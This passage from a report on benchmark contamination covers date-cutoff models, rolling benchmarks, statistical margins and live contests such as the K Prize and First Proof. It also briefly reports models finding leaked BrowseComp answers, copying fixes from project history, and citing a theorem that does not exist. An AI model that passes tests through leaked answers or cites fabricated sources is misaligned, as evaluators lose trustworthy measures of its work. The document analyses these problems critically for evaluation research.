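2. Suppose the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth. The new forecast is p = (1 − w)h + wy.
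3. The remaining error is p − y = (1 − w)(h − y).
4. The new loss is therefore (1 − w)²b.
5. The gain is b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

Leakage inflates the score by w(2 − w) times the loss the model would have had without leakage. One example is an event that happened and that the model would have given a 40% chance without leakage.

| w | Forecast | Loss | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
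| 0 | 40% | 0.360 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.176 | 0.184 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.090 | 0.270 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.360 | 100% |

Half the leaked signal yields three quarters of the full gain because halving an error leaves only a quarter of its square. If the forecast without the leak had been 90%, even a perfect leak could have reduced the squared error by only 0.01.

The algebra holds if step 2 does, but step 2 assumes that leaks never mislead the model. Applying the rule to a whole set of questions with a single value of w also assumes that the model absorbs each leak equally well. To test this, Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into five groups by the censored twin's loss. They estimated w from how far the informed twin's probabilities had moved, without using the gains they wanted to predict. With 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest.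 The prediction fell within the confidence interval in four of the five groups at 16 documents and in three at 64.

The rule missed by the most in the hardest group, where it predicted too large a gain. At 64 documents, the informed twin had moved about half the way to the truth in the three easiest groups but only 16% of the way in the hardest. If a model gives 20% to an event that happens, its honest loss is 0.64. The rule predicts a gain of 0.48 with w at 0.5, but the gain is only 0.19 with w at 0.16. The twin may have moved less in the hardest group because models update in odds. Evidence strong enough to move a forecast from 50% to 73% moves a forecast of 5% only to about 12%, which is 8% of the way to the truth instead of 46%.

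Sorting questions by the censored twin's loss puts some in the hardest group only because that twin was unlucky on them. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions into thirds by how uncertain human forecasters had been. With 64 documents, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053, ordered from the least uncertain third to the most, so they didn't rise with difficulty. With 16 documents, the most uncertain third gained nothing, although the rule had predicted a gain of 0.125. The rule helps explain why a faint leak can matter, but it is a poor basis for correcting scores on hard questions.

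The twins also learned differently from a frontier model. Zhang and Stadie used LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They added the leaks at the very end of training, to a small body of text, and Hubble's results suggest that both the late timing and the small amount of text strengthen memory. On the other hand, the original model's training data ran into 2026, so even the censored twin may have known some of the outcomes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further exposure, which may be smaller than the effect of first exposure.

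### Models whose data stop at a date

Another way to control exposure is to train a model only on text written up to a certain date. Telling a model to ignore later text it has already seen is no substitute. ChronoGPT, by He, Lv and colleagues, is a family of small language models for economic forecasting. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on a similar project for old Polish texts, describes ChronoGPT as a series of yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. The 2010 version therefore cannot have learned about events in 2011.

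*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used ChronoGPT and a similar family, DatedGPT, to study models that read statements by the US Federal Reserve. Economists use language models to turn such statements into forecasts, but a model given a statement from 2021 may have been trained on text that reports the rise in inflation in 2022.

To measure the memory separately, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each model only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The AUC here is the probability that a model scores a strong quarter higher than a weak one.

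| Model | Could its data include the outcomes? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, always a version from before the figure came out | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, data to 2011 | Only up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, data to 2024 | Nearly all | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Most | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Most | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | Most | 0.83 |

Guessing gives 0.5 in theory, but the 2011 version of ChronoGPT got 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about. It probably associated certain dates or eras with growth. Comparing a modern model with 0.5 would therefore count some lucky associations as memory. The problem was worse in a second set of questions, on whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates. DatedGPT versions that couldn't know the answers scored 0.79 on 31 of them, so Arunkumar and colleagues drew no conclusion from that set.

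Six of the seven modern models beat ChronoGPT, which had not seen the answers in training, on the growth questions after a correction for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence that the six memorized which years had strong growth. It is unclear whether they also memorized individual quarters, because few years had both strong and weak quarters.

The comparison can't fully separate the effect of memory from that of size, because ChronoGPT has about 1.55 billion parameters and the modern models have up to 14 billion. The 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data covered nearly every outcome, did no better overall than the 2011 version, and the modern model closest to it in size was only 0.02 ahead. None of the seven modern models' leads over the 2024 version remained statistically significant after the correction. Arunkumar and colleagues also compared each fixed version's results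 on quarters before and after its own cutoff and found no clear difference. Small models may retain few of these outcomes even when their training data included them, or the test may be too weak to detect what they retain.

It is also unresolved whether this memory improves forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues fed each model's reading of the statements into a program that estimates current growth before the official figure appears. Replacing ChronoGPT, which never knew the outcomes, with a model that could know them changed the typical error by between a 0.9% increase and a 3.4% decrease. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only improvements of 8.8% to 13.1%. The program was also no better than the average of past growth, so the null result is very weak evidence about whether memory helps.

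### General relativity from the physics of 1911

In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a much more ambitious use of a time-limited model. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence. The system could not recall the finished theory if its training data really stopped in 1911.

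Nobody seems to have run this test as proposed. The closest attempt is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by Nature, describes what he tried. Hla gave the model descriptions of physical observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and often just imitated the phrasing of old physics texts.

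Hla's cutoff makes the task harder than Hassabis's, because a model with a 1900 cutoff doesn't have special relativity either. But his later training stages could make it easier. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one of Hla's published models, describes reinforcement learning on observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. If the scoring program was built around modern physics, its rewards could have led the model towards modern ideas without any later text entering the training data. An answer from that version about pulses of light would then be weaker evidence of discovery.

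Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The newspaper article reports that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, and that historical collections contain wrong dates and digitisation errors. Hla's card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some post-1900 data, and he trained a separate base model without it.

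Measuring how well a model predicts text on average doesn't reveal such leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. To encode each byte of the later text, the standard GPT-1900 base model needs 40% more bits, talkie needs 41% more, and Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, needs 42% more. The later text is clearly less familiar to GPT-1900, even though its training data included some text from after 1900. A handful of pages about relativity would hardly change that average, but they could invalidate Hassabis's test.

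The available models are also too weak for a failure to be strong evidence. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the chat version of talkie scored 23 on questions about historical knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Talkie was the best model at judging which wording was likely in its period, so it can recognise the language of 1930 while knowing little about the world at that time. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't form new explanatory hypotheses and could at most work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. Hla's results don't really test that claim, because his model has only 3.29 billion parameters and its base was trained on about 22 billion tokens. Even talkie was trained on less than a fiftieth as much data as Llama 3, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave less text than talkie had.

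## Benchmarks refreshed with newer material

Few test makers can decide when a model's training data ends, but they can keep changing the questions. In a rolling benchmark, they add new questions and drop old ones on a schedule, so that some questions are always newer than most models. This is probably the most practical kind of temporal holdout for everyday use. However, the new questions are sometimes less new than they look, and there are never very many of them.

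### How a rolling benchmark works

LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues launched in 2024, is the best-known example, and it supplied the problems behind GPT-4o's drop at its cutoff. It works roughly as follows:

1. A program collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each contest.
2. The makers remove problems that a program can't mark reliably, such as those with several correct answers, and write hidden test cases where the site doesn't publish its own.
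3. For each model, the evaluator chooses a window of dates that starts after the model's training cutoff.
4. The model writes a program for each problem in the window, and gets credit if the program passes every test.
5. When a newer model arrives, its window starts later. Older problems no longer count for that model, though they still count for earlier ones.

In the third step, the evaluator can start the window at the stated cutoff, which gives her more problems, or at the release date, which is safer.

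Testing a model on problems published after its training cutoff works only while somebody keeps collecting new ones. LiveCodeBench's sixth release, from 2025, has 1,055 problems dated from May 2023 to April 2025. All of them predate the training cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, which is June 2026.

### Collecting software tasks automatically

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of larger coding tasks. Like those in SWE-bench Verified, each task consists of a reported problem, the unfixed code, and tests from the real fix.

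The team, at the cloud company Nebius, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from over 30,000 Python projects. Simple rules, such as requiring a change to include tests and affect no more than 15 files, reduced these to about 153,400. A language model then wrote installation instructions for the projects, and the instructions worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Finally, a program ran each task's tests before and after the real fix. It kept the task only if at least one test failed before the fix and all the tests that had failed passed afterwards. The team published the remaining 21,336 tasks mainly as training material and selected 294 of them for the first version of the benchmark.

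People can't check 21,000 tasks by hand, so the team trained a model to imitate human ratings of SWE-bench tasks. The model was right about whether a task's tests were fair in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common rating. It was right about whether the task description was clear in 79% of cases, no better than always giving the more common rating. OpenAI found many faulty tests in benchmarks that people had checked, so SWE-rebench probably contains plenty too.

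The team runs every model five times in the same setup, and marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes tasks older than the model's release. A DeepSeek model from March 2025 solved 39.7% of SWE-benchVerified but 21.3% of new tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the first score. The gap alone is weak evidence of this, because people had removed many unsolvable tasks from SWE-bench Verified but not from the new tasks.

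SWE-rebench is still active. Its leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026) lists 57 tasks for February 2026. The next update combined tasks from March, April and part of May into one batch of 110, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026). Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, lists 860 leaderboard tasks in total.

### MathArena and the 2024 AIME

MathArena began by testing models on problems from human mathematics competitions soon after each competition took place. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 149 problems from five competitions held in 2025.

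They also used the new problems to check for contamination in older ones. The AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and developers often reported scores on the 2024 edition. The team used human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty between 2024 and 2025. A model that matches the top 10% of students in 2025 should also match the top 10% in 2024 if it hasn't seen the problems from either year.

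Most models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B did nearly 60% better. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition. Balunović and colleagues conclude that most leading models had seen the 2024 AIME, and suggest that HMMT problems were less likely to be in training data.

This is fairly good evidence because it uses human scores to adjust for difficulty, which few comparisons by date have. But people and models don't always find the same problems hard. All the models answered the same 60 AIME problems, so if the 2025 ones happened to suit models less, every model would look contaminated. That can't explain why QwQ was so far ahead of the others.

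MathArena has since retired all its competition benchmarks because models had nearly reached the maximum score and might have seen the problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements, which use new research papers from arXiv. The main one, ArXivMath, comes out monthly, and MathArena retires each edition after three months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts and rejects about 95% of them. It then extracts one question with a definite answer from each remaining paper, and checks that the paper supports the answer and that the result is new. A person reviews the remaining questions. Each edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human work.

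The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, 25 of them from papers that resolved an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the October questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 79.8%.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about equally well on editions from before and after their release, and take this as a sign that the protection works. The sign is weak, because *Test of Time* showed that when a model writes the questions from papers, scores can be level across older and newer papers even if the older ones were probably in the training data. Retiring each edition after three months is better protection.

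New questions also don't stop developers from training on the same kind of question. Dekoninck and colleagues showed this by running their process on older papers to make almost 6,000 training questions. Training a small Qwen model on them raised its ArXivMath score by 2.8 points. It also gained 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of a companion test, which checks whether models recognise false mathematical claims. The scores don't show whether the model became better at mathematics or just more familiar with the format.

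### New questions with old content

The day after the first 2025 AIME exam, a researcher used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to search online for similar problems and found the first question already on the question-and-answer site Quora. The question asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70.

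Balunović and colleagues then searched more systematically and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easier problems, and the team judged that they didn't affect the overall results. A program that collects exercises from the web will presumably pick up more repeats than these competitions contain, because competition organisers try hard to avoid them.

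Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, argue that test makers should therefore check that the knowledge behind a question is new, as well as the question. Their program does this with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts with start and end dates:

1. It looks for facts that changed after a model's cutoff. In 2023, for example, Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.
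2. It finds a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change that mentions both Messi and the new team in its summary.
3. It fills in a template to produce the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" and gives the model the article to read.
4. For harder versions, it adds irrelevant articles or asks about a chain of facts, such as who coaches Messi's team.

One version offers the outdated answer as an option, which helps show when a model relies on memory instead of the article. Human reviewers found that about 97% of the answers were correct. Updating the benchmark takes only a new copy of Wikidata and no human work, but the published results cover models from 2023 and 2024.

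Wu and colleagues call their questions strictly contamination-free, which is a little too strong. Messi announced his move in June 2023 and joined in July, so a model whose data ended between those dates could have read about it. The method is also limited to questions about facts. It is much harder to list everything a programming problem requires and check that all of it is new.

Claims in fact-checking tests can also be newer than the facts that settle them. If a politician says in October 2026 that unemployment doubled between 2007 and 2010, the answer may already be in the training data of a model trained in 2025. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that only 4.1% of the evidence in QuanTemp++, a collection of claims, was dated after the claim it concerned. Excluding the later evidence left the top five search results unchanged for 70.4% of claims. A model that judges such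 claims correctly may be good at fact-checking, but its score is weak evidence of how it handles new events.

### Finding the answers during the test

A model that never trained on an item may still find the answer during the test if it can search the web. ArXivMath's source papers are public, so MathArena gives models Python and mathematical software but no internet access. SWE-rebench switches off web search for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A third, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked its runs by hand. In coding tasks, the project's own history may also include the fix, and some models copied such fixes in SWE-bench Pro.

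Test makers can't switch off the web in a test of web search. The questions in OpenAI's BrowseComp are about facts that are hard to find online, and some of the answers have leaked onto the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check showed that the model had sometimes found the leaked answers. The check flagged 11 problems in the version of the test that used several agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The check also flagged 11 problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only 5 right on the rerun. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

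These changes are tiny, though they include only the cases that the check caught, and an earlier version missed all of them. Rerunning the flagged problems is better than marking them wrong, because a model may find a leaked answer to a question it could have solved anyway. Exposure during a test is also easier to investigate than contamination in training, because an evaluator can read the record of what the model searched for and opened but usually can't read the training data.

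### Ageing items and shifting difficulty

The 2025 AIME questions were new in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 99.79% on the exam and warned that contamination may have inflated the result. The model's public web data ran to May 2025, three months after the exam.

Under a strict release-date rule, benchmark items can become too old within days. The version of GPT-5.4 on SWE-rebench's leaderboard is dated 5 March 2026, so every task in the February set is older than the model. OpenAI probably didn't train on those tasks in its last few weeks of work on the model, but the dates alone can't rule it out.

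Question difficulty also changes from one window to the next. All five models for which Dekoninck and colleagues list monthly results did worse on ArXivMath in October 2026 than in September. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by only about 1 point, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 64.2% to 45.7%. The October questions may just have been harder, so Kimi's drop need not indicate contamination.

Changes in method can have a similar effect. On SWE-rebench, Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% in January 2026 to 58.5% in February. Between the two rounds, the team removed a limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked examples from the instructions, and started supplying the function names that some tests require. These scores therefore don't show how much easier the February tasks were. Comparing models within one window is safer than comparing one model across several.

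That makes progress harder to track, since evaluators rarely pay to run old models on each new set. MathArena fills the gaps with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then uses them to predict the missing results. Dekoninck and colleagues use it to compare o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, with GPT-6.1 Sol on the current questions. O4-mini gets 17.6%, a figure that depends heavily on the statistical model, and GPT-6.1 Sol gets 80.6%.

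### How much a small set can show

Suppose a model answers 80% of 30 new questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the kind we care about, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.143,

where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. The model's true success rate on such questions could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The table gives the margin for several real sets, assuming a score of 80% on each.

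| Set | Questions | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 14.3 |
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 | 57 | 10.4 |
| SWE-rebench, March to May 2026 | 110 | 7.5 |
| ArXivMath, three active editions | 157 | 6.3 |
| SWE-rebench, all leaderboard tasks | 860 | 2.7 |

The margin of error for the difference between two sets is even larger. With 30 questions in each set and scores near 80%, it is about 20 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 65% between two years of the AIME could easily be due to chance.

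Running the model several times on the same questions doesn't solve this, because it shows how much the model's answers vary but not how much the score would change with other questions. SWE-rebench gives Claude Opus 4.6 65.3% for February with a standard error of 0.66 points, which reflects only the variation between five runs. With 57 tasks, the 95% margin for the choice of tasks is about 12 points. The margins in the 2025 MathArena study are also too small to cover the choice of questions. Balunović and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 87.6% ± 2.7 over four competitions, which matches a calculation that treats four attempts at the same problem as four separate problems. Counting each problem once gives a margin of about 5.5 points.

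Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because both answer the same easy and hard items. But even then, 30 questions give limited precision. Suppose model A solves 24 and model B solves 19, with six questions that only A solved and one that only B solved. If the models were equally good, each of those seven questions would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur one time in eight. A's lead of 17 percentage points would therefore not be statistically significant.

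### Freshness, size and quality

A test maker needs about 680 questions to get the margin of error down to 3 points at a score of 80%. At SWE-rebench's February rate of 57 tasks a month, collecting them would take a year, and by then the first tasks would be older than many of the models under test. The larger batch from March to May had a smaller margin of error, but some of its tasks were already two months old.

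Collecting more items each month usually means checking each one less carefully. MathArena's staff review every question, and Dekoninck and colleagues skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of money. Their benchmark of computer-checked proofs appears only once a quarter because preparing the statements is expensive, and the September edition has 53 questions. AntiLeakBench can produce as many questions as there are changed facts in Wikidata, but the questions are simple.

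It's possible to get a large, fresh set by giving up questions altogether. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 texts published in July 2026, including news, fiction, code and scientific papers, and measured how well 80 models predict them. A model that predicts a text well can in principle compress it into fewer bits, so the score is

compression rate = 100 × (bits needed) / (8 × length in bytes).

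A page of 1,000 bytes takes 8,000 bits uncompressed. If a model compresses it to 500 bits, its compression rate is 6.25%, and lower is better. Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.00%, and Meta's older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.79%. Nobody has to write or check any answers, so large monthly sets cost little.

The method needs token probabilities, and it tests prediction instead of problem-solving. Tan and colleagues found that models with lower rates tend to score higher on MMLU, but MMLU is an old public benchmark that many models have probably seen. New text also repeats old text, as when a news story quotes a law or a programmer copies a standard function.

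## Live contests and questions kept secret until the test

The makers of a rolling benchmark usually have to take a developer's word for when a model's training ended. Contest organisers can avoid this by collecting the models before writing the questions, or by keeping finished questions secret until the test begins. The strength of the resulting evidence depends on who held the questions and the model, who ran the model, and who graded the answers. The table compares the K Prize, a contest for open coding models; the Olympiad, a mathematics competition for school students; and First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems.

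| Test | Who held the questions beforehand | Who held the model | Who ran it | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K Prize, 2025 | Nobody, because they did not exist yet | The organisers, after the deadline | The organisers | A program, using software tests |
| Olympiad 2025, Google DeepMind | The Olympiad | The company | The company | The Olympiad |
| Olympiad 2025, OpenAI | The Olympiad | The company | The company | Former medallists working with OpenAI |
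| Olympiad 2026, Huawei and RedNote | The Olympiad | The companies | The companies | The Olympiad |
| First Proof, first batch | The mathematicians who wrote them | Participants or AI companies | Participants | Nobody formally |
| First Proof, later batches | The mathematicians who wrote them | Mostly AI companies, behind APIs | The organisers | About 30 expert referees |

### The K Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced the K Prize in December 2024. He promised $1 million to the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of its tasks. The tasks have the same format as those in SWE-bench, but Konwinski wanted a version that nobody could have trained on.

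Teams in the first round of the K Prize had to submit their systems by 12 March 2025. Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next* reports that 616 teams entered. The organisers then built the test from problems that users had reported on GitHub after the deadline, and ran the entries on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. According to *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, the systems ran offline, so they couldn't look up a fix during the test.

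This temporal holdout is hard to improve on. The organisers already had the frozen models when the questions first arose, so they didn't need to know any training cutoffs. However, only open-weight models could enter, which in early 2025 excluded the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results* compares this with the best SWE-bench scores at the time, 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 34% on the full benchmark.

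Contamination may not explain the whole gap between 75% and 7.5%, because the contests also had different rules and tasks. The K Prize limited computing power, which favours small models, while the leaders on SWE-bench could use the largest commercial ones. People had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and even the two SWE-bench scores are 41 points apart, although both sets had been public for months. Konwinski was unsure whether to blame contamination or the challenge of collecting new issues.

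The DeepSeek model scored 21.3% on SWE-rebench's new tasks from that spring, almost three times the K Prize's winning score. The tasks were not identical, but the gap suggests that the K Prize's limits on size and compute account for a good part of the low score.

The organisers could separate the causes better by running the winning system on old SWE-bench tasks under the K Prize's limits. If it solved 10% of those tasks, contamination and any difference in difficulty would together account for only 2.5 points of the 67.5-point gap, but they would account for almost half if it solved 40%.

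Konwinski wrote in 2025 that he was working on the next phase, but no results from a second round seem to have appeared. So 7.5% is the contest's only winning score, and it is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth 7 points and requiring a full proof. The organisers keep the problems secret until the exam, so a model can't have trained on them before then unless somebody leaked one or an older problem matches.

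In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI tested its model outside the contest and had three former medallists mark the proofs. Official grading is better evidence because a sympathetic grader may overlook a gap in a proof. But both companies ran their own unreleased models, so outsiders had to trust that nobody had helped the models.

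AI systems achieved their first perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, got 42 out of 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules strictly banned human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

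Giving companies the problems late protects the students' exam but makes the test of the models less secure. By then hundreds of people have seen the problems, and solutions usually appear online within hours. A company that follows the rules gains nothing from this, but outsiders can't confirm that it followed the rules.

Outside runs of public models are easier to check. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. The Olympiad's graders did not award these scores, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. But the weights of Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, are public, so anyone with a copy that predates the exam can repeat the test offline and have independent experts mark the proofs. MathArena has tested models on other competitions in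 a similar way.

Six problems are also a very small sample. A model that can solve 61% of such problems would still solve all six about one time in 20. If a company tried ten equally strong models and announced only the best result, its chance of a perfect score would be about 40%, assuming the attempts were independent. Luck is unlikely to explain six perfect scores by different systems, but the systems all answered the same problems, which may have suited AI particularly well.

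### First Proof: secret questions, unsupervised runs

First Proof is a project by research mathematicians who test AI on problems from their own work. In February 2026, they posted ten questions that they had already answered but not published, together with the encrypted answers. Anyone could work on the questions for a week before they released the solutions.

This protected the questions, but it did not ensure that the models worked without human help. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February and believed that at least five were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that it ran the model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes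 suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful. A person who picks out a promising strategy may have done some of the difficult work for the model.

Scientific American later reported that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models. Better models, more compute or human help could explain the gap. Nobody outside the companies could tell which, because participants ran their own systems and there was no formal grading.

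### What changed in the second batch

The organisers took over the runs and the grading in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure. Each of the ten problems had a proof of at most eight pages that had not appeared publicly. The contributors agreed not to discuss candidate problems with AI systems except under **zero data retention**, meaning that the provider does not keep the questions or the replies. They also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September.

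In April, the contributors gave the candidate problems to versions of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates, one because the answer followed immediately from a published result and the other because a model found a paper that led quickly to the answer. None of the models solved any of the final ten. GPT-5.5 Pro wasn't available with zero data retention, so the organisers left it out of the screening.

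The screening made it less likely that a problem was easier than it looked or already in the literature. But a score on these ten problems doesn't show how often AI can solve ordinary research problems in mathematics, because the contributors had looked for problems that need an unusual idea and the screening models had failed on all of them.

First Proof ran four systems itself between 28 May and 1 June. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to break up a problem and check the work. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, without further human input. The systems could use only publicly available models, which excluded Google's mathematics system Aletheia, as 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*.

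These rules largely removed the doubts about human help and secret models. But First Proof's machines ran only the harnesses, which sent the questions through APIs to models on the companies' servers. Sending the questions out matters less when the organisers use each one only once. Secrecy before the test still depends on trusting the contributors. One problem came from an unpublished paper that the mathematician Larry Guth had worked on years earlier, as a postdoc, so the problem's date alone can't show that a model never saw it.

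The 30 referees met at Harvard to read the 39 solutions. Two or three of them read each solution, with the system's name replaced by an animal name. They rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or not worth saving. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. The editors then gave each solution one verdict, and the first two ratings counted as a pass.

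Human grading mattered for Guth's problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily derived the result from a theorem it attributed to one of his earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. A grader who didn't check the citation could have accepted the proof as valid, or taken the citation as evidence that the problem was already in print.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The table lists results from this batch and the next one, in October.

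| Batch | System | Main model | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
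| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

In June, ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of server errors at OpenAI, and Momus had technical faults too, so both scores may be too low.

### New problems close to old ones

An unpublished problem can still be close to published work. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination with earlier literature as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution already in print. Further from that extreme, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as real research if a person did it.

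Richard Schwartz had recently proved a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years, and he contributed a variant of it to the second batch. He had worked on the original conjecture on and off for about four years. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof. In places, ProofCouncil reused his terms and labels without citing him.

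This is useful mathematical work, and it doesn't count as contamination if the criterion is whether the question or its solution was in the training data. But it doesn't show that the models could have found Schwartz's original idea.

A problem in lattice theory is better evidence of that kind of ability. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported four to five months of serious effort on it, and wrote that the conjecture behind it had little literature. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Referees noted that the model's proof followed the same general strategy as the human one. That similarity would be suspicious on a public benchmark, but the human proof was unpublished, so if it stayed secret, the model must have found the strategy independently.

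ProofCouncil also solved a problem about random differential equations using a different method than the contributors used, and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the problems nobody solved were not necessarily harder. According to 王, she thinks their subjects and methods of proof were further from the published literature. If she is right, another set of problems that were equally hard but less familiar could give a lower pass rate.

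The June test is harder to interpret because the harnesses had internet access and could download papers. They couldn't find the unpublished solutions, but they could find related results, so a reader can't always tell whether a model remembered a technique or looked it up. Mathematicians also look things up, so internet access is reasonable if the aim is to measure usefulness in research. Testing what the model can do by itself would need a second run offline.

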